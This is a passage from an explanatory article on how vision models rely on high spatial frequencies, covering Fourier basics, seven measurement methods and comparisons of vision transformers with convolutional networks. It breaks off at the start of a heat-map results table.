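# How architecture, pretraining scale and data change high-frequency reliance in vision models

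## What does it mean for a vision model to rely on high frequencies?

An image classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". A photograph of a cat contains many clues to its label: the outline of the animal, its colour, the grain of its fur, the sofa underneath it, faint pixel patterns from the camera. Training rewards only correct labels, so a network may learn to use clues that no person would, and some of those clues lie in very fine detail. High-frequency reliance is the degree to which a model's correct answers depend on that detail. Blur, resizing and JPEG compression can destroy fine detail while the picture still looks much the same to a person, so a classifier that depends on it may fail for no visible reason.

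### Spatial frequency

Image classifiers commonly take images 224 pixels wide and 224 high, such as a photograph of a tabby cat on a sofa. Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness varies across such an image. A mathematical operation called the Fourier transform expresses the photograph exactly as a sum of waves of light and dark, each with its own frequency, direction and strength.

Spatial frequency is measured here in cycles per image, the number of times a wave goes from light to dark and back across the width of the picture. In a photo of a cat on a sofa, waves at two or three cycles per image carry only the coarse layout, a dark mass in the middle with something paler around it. Ears, legs and the broad stripes of the coat appear at around ten or twenty cycles, while whiskers, single hairs and the weave of the sofa need much higher frequencies. The highest frequency that a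 row of 224 pixels can hold is 112 cycles, with one light pixel and one dark pixel in each cycle. A low-pass filter keeps only the frequencies below some cut-off and leaves a blurred cat, while a high-pass filter keeps only those above it and leaves faint hairs and edges. An octave is a doubling of frequency, for example from 28 to 56 cycles per image.

The share of an image that is high-frequency depends on how it is measured. For each colour channel, the Fourier transform yields 224 × 224 = 50,176 coefficients, one for every combination of horizontal and vertical frequency. On a map with zero frequency at the centre, the frequencies below 32 cycles per image fill a disc of radius 32, which contains about π × 32² ≈ 3,200 coefficients, or 6% of the total. Measured by number of coefficients, the other 94% of the image is high-frequency.

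Most of the power (the squared strength of the waves), however, is at low frequencies. In photographs of natural scenes, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, found this fall-off in six photographs and showed that it puts equal power into every octave. A thin ring of the frequency map at radius f has a circumference of 2πf, so its power is proportional to 2πf × 1/f², or 2π/f. Adding up the rings from f to 2f gives 2π ln 2, whatever f is. The low frequencies, from 1 to 32 cycles per image, span five octaves, and the range from 1 to 112 spans log₂ 112 ≈ 6.8. The low frequencies therefore carry 5/6.8, or about 73%, of the power in that range. The top octave, from 56 to 112, has about 59% of all the coefficients but only 15% of the power.

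The 73% is probably too low for the photographs that classifiers learn from. *Image generation with shortest path diffusion* (2023) reports a power-law exponent of 2.05 for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, using copies shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports 2.46, from a fit to the middle frequencies alone. If those exponents held over the whole range, the share of power below 32 cycles per image would be about 76% or 90%, respectively. High frequencies can still carry information despite their low power, and a network can multiply a weak signal by a large weight.

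### Two architectures

A convolutional network applies small learned filters at every position of the image. In the first layer of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, each filter is a grid of 7 by 7 weights for each colour channel. The network lays the grid over the pixels, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and moves the grid along. The sums form a new map, with high values where the pixels resemble the filter. A filter whose weights change gently across the grid responds to slow changes in brightness, and one whose weights alternate between positive and negative responds to fine detail. Later layers filter the maps from earlier layers, and the maps shrink, so a value deep in the network depends on a large part of the image. Finally, the network averages each map to one number and uses these averages to compute a score for every class. ConvNeXt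 is a more recent convolutional network.

A vision transformer, or ViT, first cuts the image into patches. The base-sized model, ViT-B, commonly uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches in a 224-by-224-pixel image. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, called a token, and the model adds a code for the patch's position. Self-attention layers then update each token with a weighted average of the other tokens' contents, giving more weight to tokens that match it better. Between these layers, a small network processes each token separately. Self-attention can combine information from opposite corners of the image in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network with small filters needs many layers to do so. At 14 cycles per image, one full wave spans the width of a patch, so the model can detect finer patterns only from what the first linear map keeps of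 each patch.

### Three kinds of pretraining

Pretraining is the first, large-scale training of a model, before it is adapted to or tested on a particular task. In supervised pretraining, every image has a class label, and training adjusts the network's weights to give that label a high probability. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The larger ImageNet-22K has about 14 million images, and Google's private JFT-300M has about 300 million.

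An image-text contrastive model learns from pictures and their captions, mostly taken from the web. One network turns the image into a vector and another does the same for the text. Training pulls each picture's vector towards its caption's vector and pushes it away from the vectors of the other captions in the batch. OpenAI trained the best-known example, CLIP, on 400 million pairs. Some models in OpenCLIP, its open counterpart, were trained on about two billion. Google's SigLIP trains the same way but with a different loss function.

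Self-supervised models train without labels or captions. To train Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, two networks receive different crops of the same image, and the first network is trained to match the second's output. The second network's weights are a running average of the first's. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images and DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion.

None of these objectives contains a term for frequency, so the network can lower its loss with any signal that correlates with the label, the caption or the other crop. Architecture and data are also hard to separate in practice. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* that vision transformers are harder to train than convolutional networks and need far more images, so differences between a typical ViT and a typical ResNet may partly reflect their training sets.

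### The finding of Wang and colleagues

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration that convolutional networks can use detail people can barely see, in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented at CVPR in 2020. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Then they split test pictures into low- and high-frequency parts at 12 cycles per image and gave the network each part separately. For some pictures, the network correctly classified the high-frequency part, in which people can make out almost nothing, but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks like the original to a person.

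The effect was striking but uncommon. Wang (2020), in a summary with the same title, reported it in about 600 images. In a finite dataset, some fine detail will happen to correlate with the labels, and ordinary training gives a network no reason to learn only the low frequencies. Wang did not claim that networks are inherently biased toward high frequencies.

The course of training fits this account. After one pass through the data, the network could classify about 40% of the training images correctly from frequencies up to 4 cycles per image. It learned finer detail later. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that coarse structure no longer predicted them, the network learned almost nothing from those lowest frequencies and had to memorise the images instead. They also found that batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals inside the network, increased its use of high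 frequencies. They guessed that rescaling amplifies signals that are otherwise too weak to use.

In another of their experiments, networks trained only on low-frequency pictures scored between 62% and 77% on ordinary test pictures, depending on the cut-off. Networks trained only on high-frequency pictures scored between 9% and 20%, where guessing gives 10%. Those low scores may not mean that fine detail is useless, because the test pictures also contained strong low frequencies that these networks had not been trained on. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) avoided this mismatch by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, their models reached 50% accuracy from high-frequency content that is nearly invisible to people, and more than 30% from low-frequency images that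 look like blobs of colour.

So fine detail carries a lot of information about the class, but we can't infer from this how much a network depends on it when the whole image is available. The roughly 600 CIFAR-10 images show that one network sometimes did depend on fine detail, though those images are very small.

### High-frequency, textural and imperceptible

Wang and colleagues' formal argument assumes that people perceive only the low-frequency part of an image, but their own test of an object detector gives some reason to doubt this. When they removed frequencies above 128 cycles per image, the detector's mean average precision fell from 35.6% to 27.5%, and they say that some objects in the blurred images may not be clear to a person either.

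People use fairly fine detail to recognize objects. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked 14 people to name the objects in grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs and added noise to one octave at a time. Noise did the most harm in a band about one octave wide, at around 28 to 56 cycles per image. Most of that band lies above the 32-cycle cut-off in the counting example. A low-pass filter at 32 cycles therefore removes both detail that people need and detail they cannot see, so a model's worse performance after filtering does not necessarily show that it relied on imperceptible detail. Image size also matters, because 12 cycles per image in a CIFAR-10 picture is as fine, measured in pixels, as 84 in a 224-pixel photograph.

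Texture is the pattern of a surface, and it can sit at almost any frequency. The stripes of a zebra that fills the frame are coarse, while the hairs of its coat are near the top of the range. Shape also spans many frequencies, because a sharp outline is a sum of waves from many octaves. *The Shape of Events* reduced an ImageNet photograph to its edges, split the result into bands, and found most of the energy in the low and middle bands, below about 34 cycles per image at this size. Shape bias, a score for how often a model goes by shape when shape and texture suggest different classes, is therefore different from high-frequency reliance.

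Whether a person can see a signal depends on its contrast as well as its frequency. *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity Function* (Tardif, Watson and colleagues, 2021) measured the faintest stripes that 96 adults could see. Sensitivity was greatest at 3.6 cycles per degree of visual angle, where a contrast of about 0.3% was enough. For very coarse stripes, sensitivity was roughly eight times lower, so the threshold was nearly 3%. Most people would therefore not see a gradual change in brightness across a photograph if its contrast were 1%, even though its frequency is about as low as possible. A network can still learn from this change because the pixel values record it.

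Which image frequencies people can see depends on viewing distance, so no single cut-off in cycles per image separates what they see from what they miss. If a photograph spans 8 degrees of the visual field, human sensitivity peaks at about 29 cycles per image. From twice as far away, it peaks at about 14.

### Two hypotheses about scale

The networks in these early experiments learned from at most 1.3 million images. The largest pretrained models have since learned from hundreds to more than a thousand times as many, from far more varied sources. One hypothesis is that this scale and variety remove high-frequency reliance. Wang's explanation lends it some support, because if the link between fine detail and labels is an accident of one dataset, a broader dataset should break it. If the hypothesis is right, large pretrained models should lose less accuracy on images with the high frequencies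 filtered out, and their answers should depend less on signals that people cannot see.

The other hypothesis is that scale and variety only change which signals and frequency bands a model relies on. Some faint signals may correlate with the content of photographs across the whole web, and these would remain useful however many photographs a model learns from. More data may even make them easier to pick up. A large model could then cope well with blurred images but still rely on metadata traces (the faint marks that cameras and JPEG compression leave in the pixels) or on a middle band of frequencies that earlier models relied on less. A test that removes only the highest frequencies could not show whether the reliance had disappeared or just shifted to other signals or bands.

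## How is frequency reliance measured?

Researchers measure frequency reliance with seven main tests. Their results can disagree because the tests measure three different quantities, and a model can score high on one and low on another. The first is how much of a frequency band's information remains in the model's features, the vector the network computes just before it assigns a label. The second is how much the model's decisions use that information, measured by the accuracy lost when the band is missing. The third is sensitivity, or how much adding noise in the band changes the output.

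### Two models and one photograph

Suppose two models look at a photograph of a cat. In both, the features contain one unit of evidence for "cat" from the low frequencies (L = 1) and one from the high frequencies (H = 1). Model A scores "cat" as 0.9L + 0.1H, and model B scores it as 0.5L + 0.5H. The nearest rival, "fox", always scores 0.6.

Both models give the clean photograph a score of 1 for "cat" and classify it correctly. Blur removes the high frequencies, so H = 0. Model A then scores 0.9 and is still right, but model B scores 0.5 and predicts "fox". If we instead add low-frequency noise to the sharp photograph, reducing L to 0.3, model A scores 0.27 + 0.1 = 0.37 and is wrong, while model B scores 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65 and is right. Over many such photographs, model A would lose less accuracy than model B under blur but more under low-frequency noise. Both models' features contain the same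 high-frequency evidence, so a test of what information the features contain would find no difference between them.

Deleting a single frequency from an image and adding to it measure different things. If a model's score were a weighted sum of the waves in the image, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where z is the strength of a wave and w its weight, then deleting wave k would change the score by wₖzₖ, while adding one unit of it would change the score by wₖ. In natural photographs, the strength of a wave falls roughly as 1/f, so a wave at 80 cycles per image is about a twentieth as strong as one at 4 cycles. A model with equal weights on both would be equally sensitive to both, but deleting the coarser wave would change its score about twenty times as much. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but they behave roughly like them for small changes to an image.

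### Accuracy on filtered images

The most common test is to filter the test images and measure the model's accuracy on them. As in Wang's CIFAR-10 experiment, the Fourier coefficients within a radius r of zero frequency form the low-pass image, and the rest form the high-pass image. The experimenter tries several values of r without retraining the model. The drop in accuracy estimates how much the model's decisions use the removed band.

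Filters differ between studies. Yin and colleagues keep a centred square of coefficients instead of a disc, so the highest diagonal frequency they keep is about 1.4 times the highest horizontal one. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, either blur the image or shrink it and enlarge it again. Shrinking from 224 to 64 pixels removes nearly everything above 32 cycles per image, the highest frequency that 64 pixels can represent.

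Gaussian blur has no sharp cutoff. In an image 224 pixels wide, a blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the strength of a wave at f cycles per image by exp(−2π²σ²f²/224²). With σ = 2.5, waves keep half their strength at 17 cycles and 8% at 32. With σ = 1.5, they keep half at 28 cycles and 6% at 56. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* that blurred images may therefore still contain a good part of the band from 28 to 56 cycles, which people use most to recognise objects. Researchers could then attribute an effect to low frequencies when it comes from that band.

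To compare many models at once, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reduces each accuracy curve to a single number. It divides accuracy on filtered images by accuracy on clean ones and averages this ratio over cut-offs at 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the spectrum. The low-pass images give a score for low-frequency bias, and the high-pass images give one for high-frequency bias. The ratio can exceed 1 because filtering sometimes improves accuracy.

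### Deleting one component at a time

A finer version of the test removes a narrow slice of the spectrum and leaves everything else in place. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, use the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that arranges its coefficients in a grid with the lowest frequencies at the top left. They set one diagonal of this grid to zero in every test image, transform back, and record the drop:

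contribution of diagonal k = accuracy on whole images − accuracy without diagonal k

An image 224 pixels wide has 447 diagonals but 50,176 coefficients, so deleting whole diagonals takes much less computation than deleting coefficients one at a time. Şirin and colleagues also prune the training images and train new networks on them. That experiment measures how well a network can do without the missing frequencies after training on the remaining ones, but it provides little evidence about which frequencies the first network used.

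Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, delete single frequencies, one class at a time. They record how much each deletion raises the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss can reveal changes too small to flip any label. They rank the frequencies by this rise and keep the top few per cent, for example 5%, as the "dominant frequency map" of the class.

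Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues then filter every test image, from all classes, to keep only the dominant frequencies of one class, such as "siamese cat". The true positive rate is the share of siamese cats that the model still recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of other images that it now labels as siamese cats. If both are high, those few frequencies are enough to produce the label whatever the picture shows, which they treat as a sign of a frequency shortcut.

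An earlier method removed frequencies cumulatively and has been criticised because its result depended heavily on the order of removal. Removing each frequency separately from the full image solves that problem but can miss duplicated clues. If two frequencies carry the same clue, removing either one alone may not hurt the model, even though removing both would make it fail. The second half of the procedure partly guards against this by removing nearly all frequencies at once.

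### The Fourier heat map

Sensitivity tests add something to the image instead of taking something away. For the Fourier heat map, Yin and colleagues add a single wave. Let U(i,j) be a picture of one pure wave with horizontal frequency i and vertical frequency j, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1. The perturbed image is

X + r·v·U(i,j)

where X is the original, v sets the strength of the wave and r is +1 or −1 at random. Each colour channel gets its own wave. The model classifies the perturbed images, and its error rate becomes the colour of the point (i,j) on a map with zero frequency at the centre. Doing this for every frequency fills in the map.

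The ImageNet maps use v = 15.7. Over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives a wave that rises and falls by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is faint but usually visible. The maps show only the central 63 by 63 frequencies, which reach 31 cycles per image horizontally and vertically. Their outer parts are therefore high-frequency only relative to the centre, and the maps omit the whole top octave, from 56 to 112 cycles.

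Every wave on the map has the same strength, but the image's own content gets weaker as frequency rises. Relative to the image's content at the same frequency, a wave added at 30 cycles is about ten times as strong as one added at 3 cycles. The map is still a valid measure of sensitivity to a fixed amount of noise, but we can't infer from a high error rate at 30 cycles how much the model uses the image's own content at that frequency.

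*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) applies the test to 1,000 ImageNet images and summarises each map by percentiles of its error rates. The 90th percentile, for instance, is the error rate that a tenth of the waves exceed. Percentiles make models easy to rank but don't show which frequencies caused the errors.

Yin and colleagues also add noise to whole bands. They draw random noise for every pixel, filter it to a band, rescale it to a fixed total strength and add it to the image. They then widen the band step by step, starting from either the lowest or the highest frequency.

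### Critical band masking

Critical band masking, first used to study hearing, also adds noise in bands, but it measures how much noise a model can tolerate. Subramanian and colleagues reduce grey photographs to 20% of their original contrast so that they can add strong noise without pushing pixels past black or white. They add noise to one of seven octave-wide bands at a time, with centres that double from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, which gives 29 conditions including the noiseless images. The person or network sorts each image into one of 16 classes, such as "bear" or "truck".

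For each octave they find the noise strength at which accuracy falls to 50%. They turn these thresholds into sensitivity levels: 4 if the weakest noise is enough, then 3, 2 and 1 for each doubling, and 0 if even the strongest noise is not enough. Numbering the octaves x = 0 to 6, they fit a bell curve to the seven levels:

f(x) = A·exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²)

The fit gives three properties of the model. The centre frequency is 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image, and the bandwidth, the width of the curve at half its height, is 2σ√(ln 4) octaves. The peak noise sensitivity is 2^(A−4), which halves when the model can tolerate twice as much noise in the band where it is most sensitive. For example, if μ = 4.5 and σ = 0.425, the centre is at 39.6 cycles per image and the bandwidth is one octave, so the band runs from 28 to 56 cycles per image, which matches the human band.

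The noise has the same power in every octave. Photographs also have roughly equal power in every octave, so the ratio of noise to image is about the same in all seven bands. This makes the test fairer to high frequencies than the heat map is. The test's weak point is its bell curve fit, which can merge two separate bands of vulnerability into one wide band.

The fixed 50% threshold also makes the band look very wide for models that are inaccurate on grey, low-contrast images. If a model classifies 52% of these images correctly without noise, a little noise in any octave will push its accuracy below the threshold. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore divide each accuracy by the model's accuracy on the same low-contrast images without noise. They also use the whole ImageNet validation set and all 1,000 classes, whereas Subramanian and colleagues used 1,100 images in total across 29 conditions.

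### Gradients and adversarial perturbations

Both noise tests need many runs of the model. A gradient gives sensitivity to every frequency in one calculation, though only for very small changes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is itself an image, where each value is how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proves that the Fourier transform of the pixel gradient is the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. The pixels are the inverse Fourier transform of the coefficients, so by the chain rule, applying the adjoint (the conjugate transpose) of the inverse transform to the pixel gradient gives the coefficient gradient. With the usual scaling, the Fourier transform is unitary, meaning that it preserves lengths, so the adjoint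 of its inverse is the Fourier transform itself.

To get a profile, they average the gradient over the colour channels, transform it, square the strength of each coefficient and add up the squares in rings around zero frequency:

Pₖ = (power in the ring at k cycles per image) / (total power, without zero frequency)

Pₖ is averaged over 1,000 validation images. Because Pₖ is a share, it describes only how sensitivity is distributed across frequencies. A model whose gradients are ten times larger at every frequency has the same profile.

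An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels, chosen to make the model fail. Shao and colleagues look for the perturbation that raises the loss most while changing no pixel by more than 4/255 of the brightness range. They start from random noise, take repeated steps in the direction that increases the loss, and after each step trim any pixel change that exceeds the limit. They keep only the perturbations that turned a right answer into a wrong one, and compute the share of their power in each frequency octave. Other limits and another attack method gave nearly the same profiles. Paul and Chen take a similar approach, using a cosine transform and DeepFool, an attack that looks for a very small change that flips the label.

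Shao and colleagues interpret a large share of a perturbation's power in a band as reliance on that band. The size of the perturbation is limited, so an attack should concentrate it where the model responds most. But in the weighted-sum model, the best attack follows the weights w, even at frequencies where the image's own waves z are weak. The perturbation's spectrum is therefore evidence of sensitivity, and it is evidence of reliance only if the image also contains useful signal in the same band.

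### Linear probes on filtered images

A linear probe tests what information a model's features contain. The experimenter freezes the model, passes labelled images through it and trains only a linear classifier on the resulting vectors. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains each probe on 16 filtered images per class and tests it on images filtered the same way. The paper reports the average accuracy over 11 datasets, both directly and as a share of the accuracy on clean images.

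Because the probe learns from filtered images, it can use evidence that the model's usual classifier would not. In the two-model example, a probe on high-pass images could learn to put all its weight on H, and would then do equally well on A and B. A good score shows that a linear classifier can extract the information, but not that any of the model's decisions depend on it.

A successful linear probe does not show that pretraining put the information in a model's features, because a network with random weights still passes on much of its input. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), linear probes explained 91% of the variance in their targets from the features of a pretrained DINOv3 model, and 66% from the same architecture with random weights. A probe therefore needs an untrained network as a control, but the probe's settings can distort the comparison. With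 a fixed penalty on large probe weights, the figure for the random network was only 33%, because its features vary much less and the penalty affected them more.

### Shape bias

The remaining test compares reliance on shape and texture, not frequencies. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) examines whether networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. Silhouettes and outline drawings test shape alone, but networks perform poorly on pictures so unlike their training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images from 160 object pictures and 48 textures in 16 classes. One of these images has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

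The model classifies each image, and its answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. If S is the number of shape answers and T the number of texture answers, then

shape bias = S / (S + T)

The shape bias score excludes answers that match neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the score therefore doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. A model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a model has become worse at recognising textures, with no improvement on shapes.

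Measured shape bias also depends on which classes the networks can choose from. Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. When the networks could choose any class, an average of 4% of their answers were correct for shape and 21% were correct for texture. When they could choose only the benchmark's own classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape bias computed from these averages would be 0.16 with all classes allowed and 0.40 with only the benchmark's classes, for the same networks and images.

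The images don't separate shape and texture cleanly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) notes that the texture part also carries colour and pieces of contour, so an "elephant" answer may not come from texture. Style transfer also adds texture to the background. When *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed texture from the background but left it on the object, shape-bias scores rose consistently across the same 86 networks. Averaging methods also vary. Subramanian and colleagues take the mean of the scores for each class, while *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) takes the median.

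### Comparing models fairly

Models differ in accuracy on unfiltered images, so the drop caused by filtering can be measured in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy. If blur reduces one model from 80% to 60% and another from 40% to 26%, the second loses fewer points (14 against 20) but a larger share of its accuracy (35% against 25%). Gavrikov and Keuper's ratio uses the share, which is usually the better choice, but it makes weak models look more robust when there are few classes. With ten classes, a model that starts at 40% and is reduced to guessing still scores 10%, a quarter of its original accuracy.

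A low score on filtered images can also mean that the images were too different from the model's training data. High-pass images have lost their average brightness and nearly all their contrast, and few training sets contain anything like them. Even small changes in how images are prepared can greatly reduce accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues shift and rescale their grey images to match the average brightness and contrast of ImageNet. Without this step, only 20 of their 76 networks classified more than half of the images correctly, even with no noise added. If a linear probe trained on the model's features for filtered images recovers most of the lost accuracy, the features still held the information, and the original classifier just hadn't been trained on such images.

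Bands also contain very different numbers of coefficients. At 224 pixels, only eight coefficients besides zero frequency lie below 1.75 cycles per image, which is why Shao and colleagues merge their two lowest octaves. A perturbation with equal power at every coefficient would put 59% of its power in the top octave and less than 0.1% below 3.5 cycles. A profile that rises towards high frequencies may therefore reflect only the number of coefficients in each band, so differences between models within one band are safer evidence than the shape of a single profile. Percentage cut-offs are ambiguous for a similar reason. A 30% cut-off is 34 cycles per image if it means 30% of the way from zero to 112 cycles, but 69 if it means the radius of the disc that contains 30% of all coefficients.

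Most pipelines resize images before the model sees them, and resizing is itself a filter. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen, an image generator that others had tested as a classifier, shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels and so receives nothing above 32 cycles per image. A model that takes 336-pixel images can receive up to 168 cycles, so a filter at 112 cycles would remove detail that a 224-pixel model never receives. Cropping also changes the number of cycles per image. The standard procedure resizes a photograph to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224, so a filter at 32 cycles per image before the crop becomes one at 28 afterwards. Gavrikov and Keuper found inconsistent image preparation in published comparisons and note that even the JPEG decoder can shift results. They ran all their models on one system with identical image preparation.

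## Do vision transformers rely less on high frequencies than convolutional networks?

In 2021 and 2022, five research teams compared vision transformers (ViTs) with convolutional networks, and most of them concluded that ViTs rely less on high frequencies. The claim holds fairly well for the plain ViT, the basic design described earlier, but not for every transformer. Most of the models compared also differed in much more than architecture.

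### Attacks restricted to one band

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested publicly available ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images. For each image, they computed an adversarial perturbation in 40 steps, limiting how far any pixel could change. They took the cosine transform of the perturbation, kept either the low-frequency block (32 by 32 coefficients) or the high-frequency block (192 by 192), transformed it back and added the result to the image. Each coefficient step in this transform is half a cycle per image, so the boundary between the blocks is at about 16 cycles per image.

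The table gives percentage accuracy for a limit of 0.003 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

| Model | Clean images | Low-frequency attack | High-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 64.3 | 53.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 64.1 | 62.3 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet in front | 84.0 | 81.4 | 29.2 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 31.1 |
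| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 64.7 | 32.5 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 79.0 | 24.4 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 66.3 | 17.1 |

Under the low-frequency attack, ViT-B and the ResNet each lose about 11 points of accuracy. Under the high-frequency attack, ViT-B still classifies 53% of the images correctly, while the ResNet classifies only 17% correctly. For this pair, nearly all of ViT-B's advantage appears under the high-frequency attack.

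The hybrid in the third row has the same transformer layers and pretraining dataset as ViT-B, but it receives the feature maps of a ResNet instead of raw patches. It is 8 points more accurate on clean images, yet its accuracy under the high-frequency attack is only 29%. T2T-ViT, which repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens before its main transformer layers, shows a similar pattern. Under the same attack, it scores 20.5% with 14 transformer layers and 31.1% with 24. Shao, Shi and colleagues suggest that the added modules learn edges, lines and other fine patterns that help on clean images but are easy to disturb.

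MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into patches but mixes them with fully connected layers instead of self-attention. It scores 32.5%, so patches alone don't seem to explain the plain ViT's robustness. But this comparison is limited because the Mixer was trained only on ImageNet, while the plain ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-22K (called ImageNet-21K in these papers).

The table is more reliable for comparing models under the same attack than for comparing the low- and high-frequency attacks on one model. The low-frequency block holds 2% of all coefficients and the high-frequency block holds 73%, so the high-frequency attack keeps far more of the original perturbation. The remaining 25%, waves that are fine in one direction and coarse in the other, are in neither block. The perturbation was also computed over the whole spectrum and then filtered, and an attack optimized within one band would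 probably do more damage.

The attack results measure sensitivity, but Shao, Shi and colleagues also argued that ViTs learn fewer high-frequency features. They displayed the output of each network's first block, where edges and lines were obvious in the ResNets and hard to find in ViT-B. To get maps of equal size, they gave the ResNets images 224 pixels wide and the ViTs images 1,792 pixels wide. Enlarging a photograph eightfold adds no detail, and each 16-pixel-wide patch then spans only two pixels of the original, so any network would receive smooth patches. The pictures therefore add little to the attack results.

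### Accuracy on filtered images

Filtering images tests reliance on high frequencies more directly. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with base and large ViTs and Mixers on filtered images from an ImageNet-like set used in a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. As a low-pass filter removed more detail, accuracy fell more sharply for the ResNets than for the ViTs or Mixers. A ResNet-50 pretrained on hashtagged photographs beat ViT-L when the filter let most frequencies through but lost to it when the filter let few through. When a high-pass filter removed more of the coarse content, the ViTs' accuracy fell most steeply.

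Both results suggest that the ViTs depended more on low frequencies and the ResNets more on high ones. One sentence in the paper describes convolutional networks as "more biased towards low-frequency features", but the paper's conclusion makes clear that this should be "high-frequency". The Mixers fell between the two. They lost accuracy faster than the ViTs in the middle of the low-pass range, and Benz and colleagues judged the overall shape of the Mixers' curves to be closer to that of the convolutional networks.

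The choice of images may have exaggerated the contrast. ResNet-50 scored 93.0% on the unfiltered competition set and 76.1% on ImageNet, a difference of 17 points. ViT-B scored 90.7% and 81.4%, a difference of only 9 points. The set seems to be especially easy for ResNets, so their accuracy has more room to drop when the images are filtered.

In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found the same contrast on ImageNet's own test images. Low-pass filtering greatly reduced the accuracy of ResNets and had much less effect on ViTs. They present the result only as curves and interpret it as weaker dependence on texture, though the test varies only frequency. Extra pretraining data probably also contributed, since their ViT-B/16 scores 84.2% on ImageNet, very close to the 84.0% that Paul and Chen list for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-22K.

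Bai and colleagues controlled for more by comparing ViT-B, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 models trained with the same data augmentations (random alterations of the training images). On unfiltered images, ViT-B scored 82.0%, ResNet-50 79.8% and ResNet-101 81.6%. ViT-B was more accurate than both ResNets on low-pass images and less accurate than both on high-pass images. ViT-B and ResNet-101 are almost equal on unfiltered images, so a difference in general ability can't easily explain why their order reverses between low-pass and high-pass images. ViT-B is much larger than ResNet-50, though, with 87 million parameters against 26 million.

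The filter's published formula keeps every wave whose horizontal or vertical frequency is low, a cross-shaped region that includes some very fine stripes. The intended region was probably a square, where both frequencies are low.

Bai and colleagues then tested three later transformers of roughly ViT-B's size. ConViT has attention layers that can behave like convolutions, while Swin and Twins build feature maps at several scales, as convolutional networks do. All three performed about as well as ViT-B on low-pass images and better on high-pass ones. Their clean accuracies were 82.3% for ConViT, 83.5% for Swin and 83.7% for Twins. The plain ViT's weak use of fine detail is therefore not common to all transformers.

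The attack results support the same conclusion. Shao, Shi and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks over the whole spectrum, and let it change each pixel by at most 0.001. ViT-B kept 39.8% accuracy and the ResNet 13.2%, but Swin-S kept only 7.9%.

A plain ViT can also learn to use fine detail without any change to its architecture. Bai and colleagues trained ViT-B by knowledge distillation, in which one network learns partly from another's outputs. With a convolutional network as the teacher, ViT-B's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 83.6%, and most of the improvement was on high-frequency content.

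### Sensitivity to single waves

Paul and Chen made Fourier heat maps for ResNet-50, ViT-L/16 and BiT, a convolutional network that Google built by scaling up the ResNet design. The table gives percentiles of each model's error rates (in per cent) across all the waves tested.

| Percentile of waves | ResNet-50 | BiT | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
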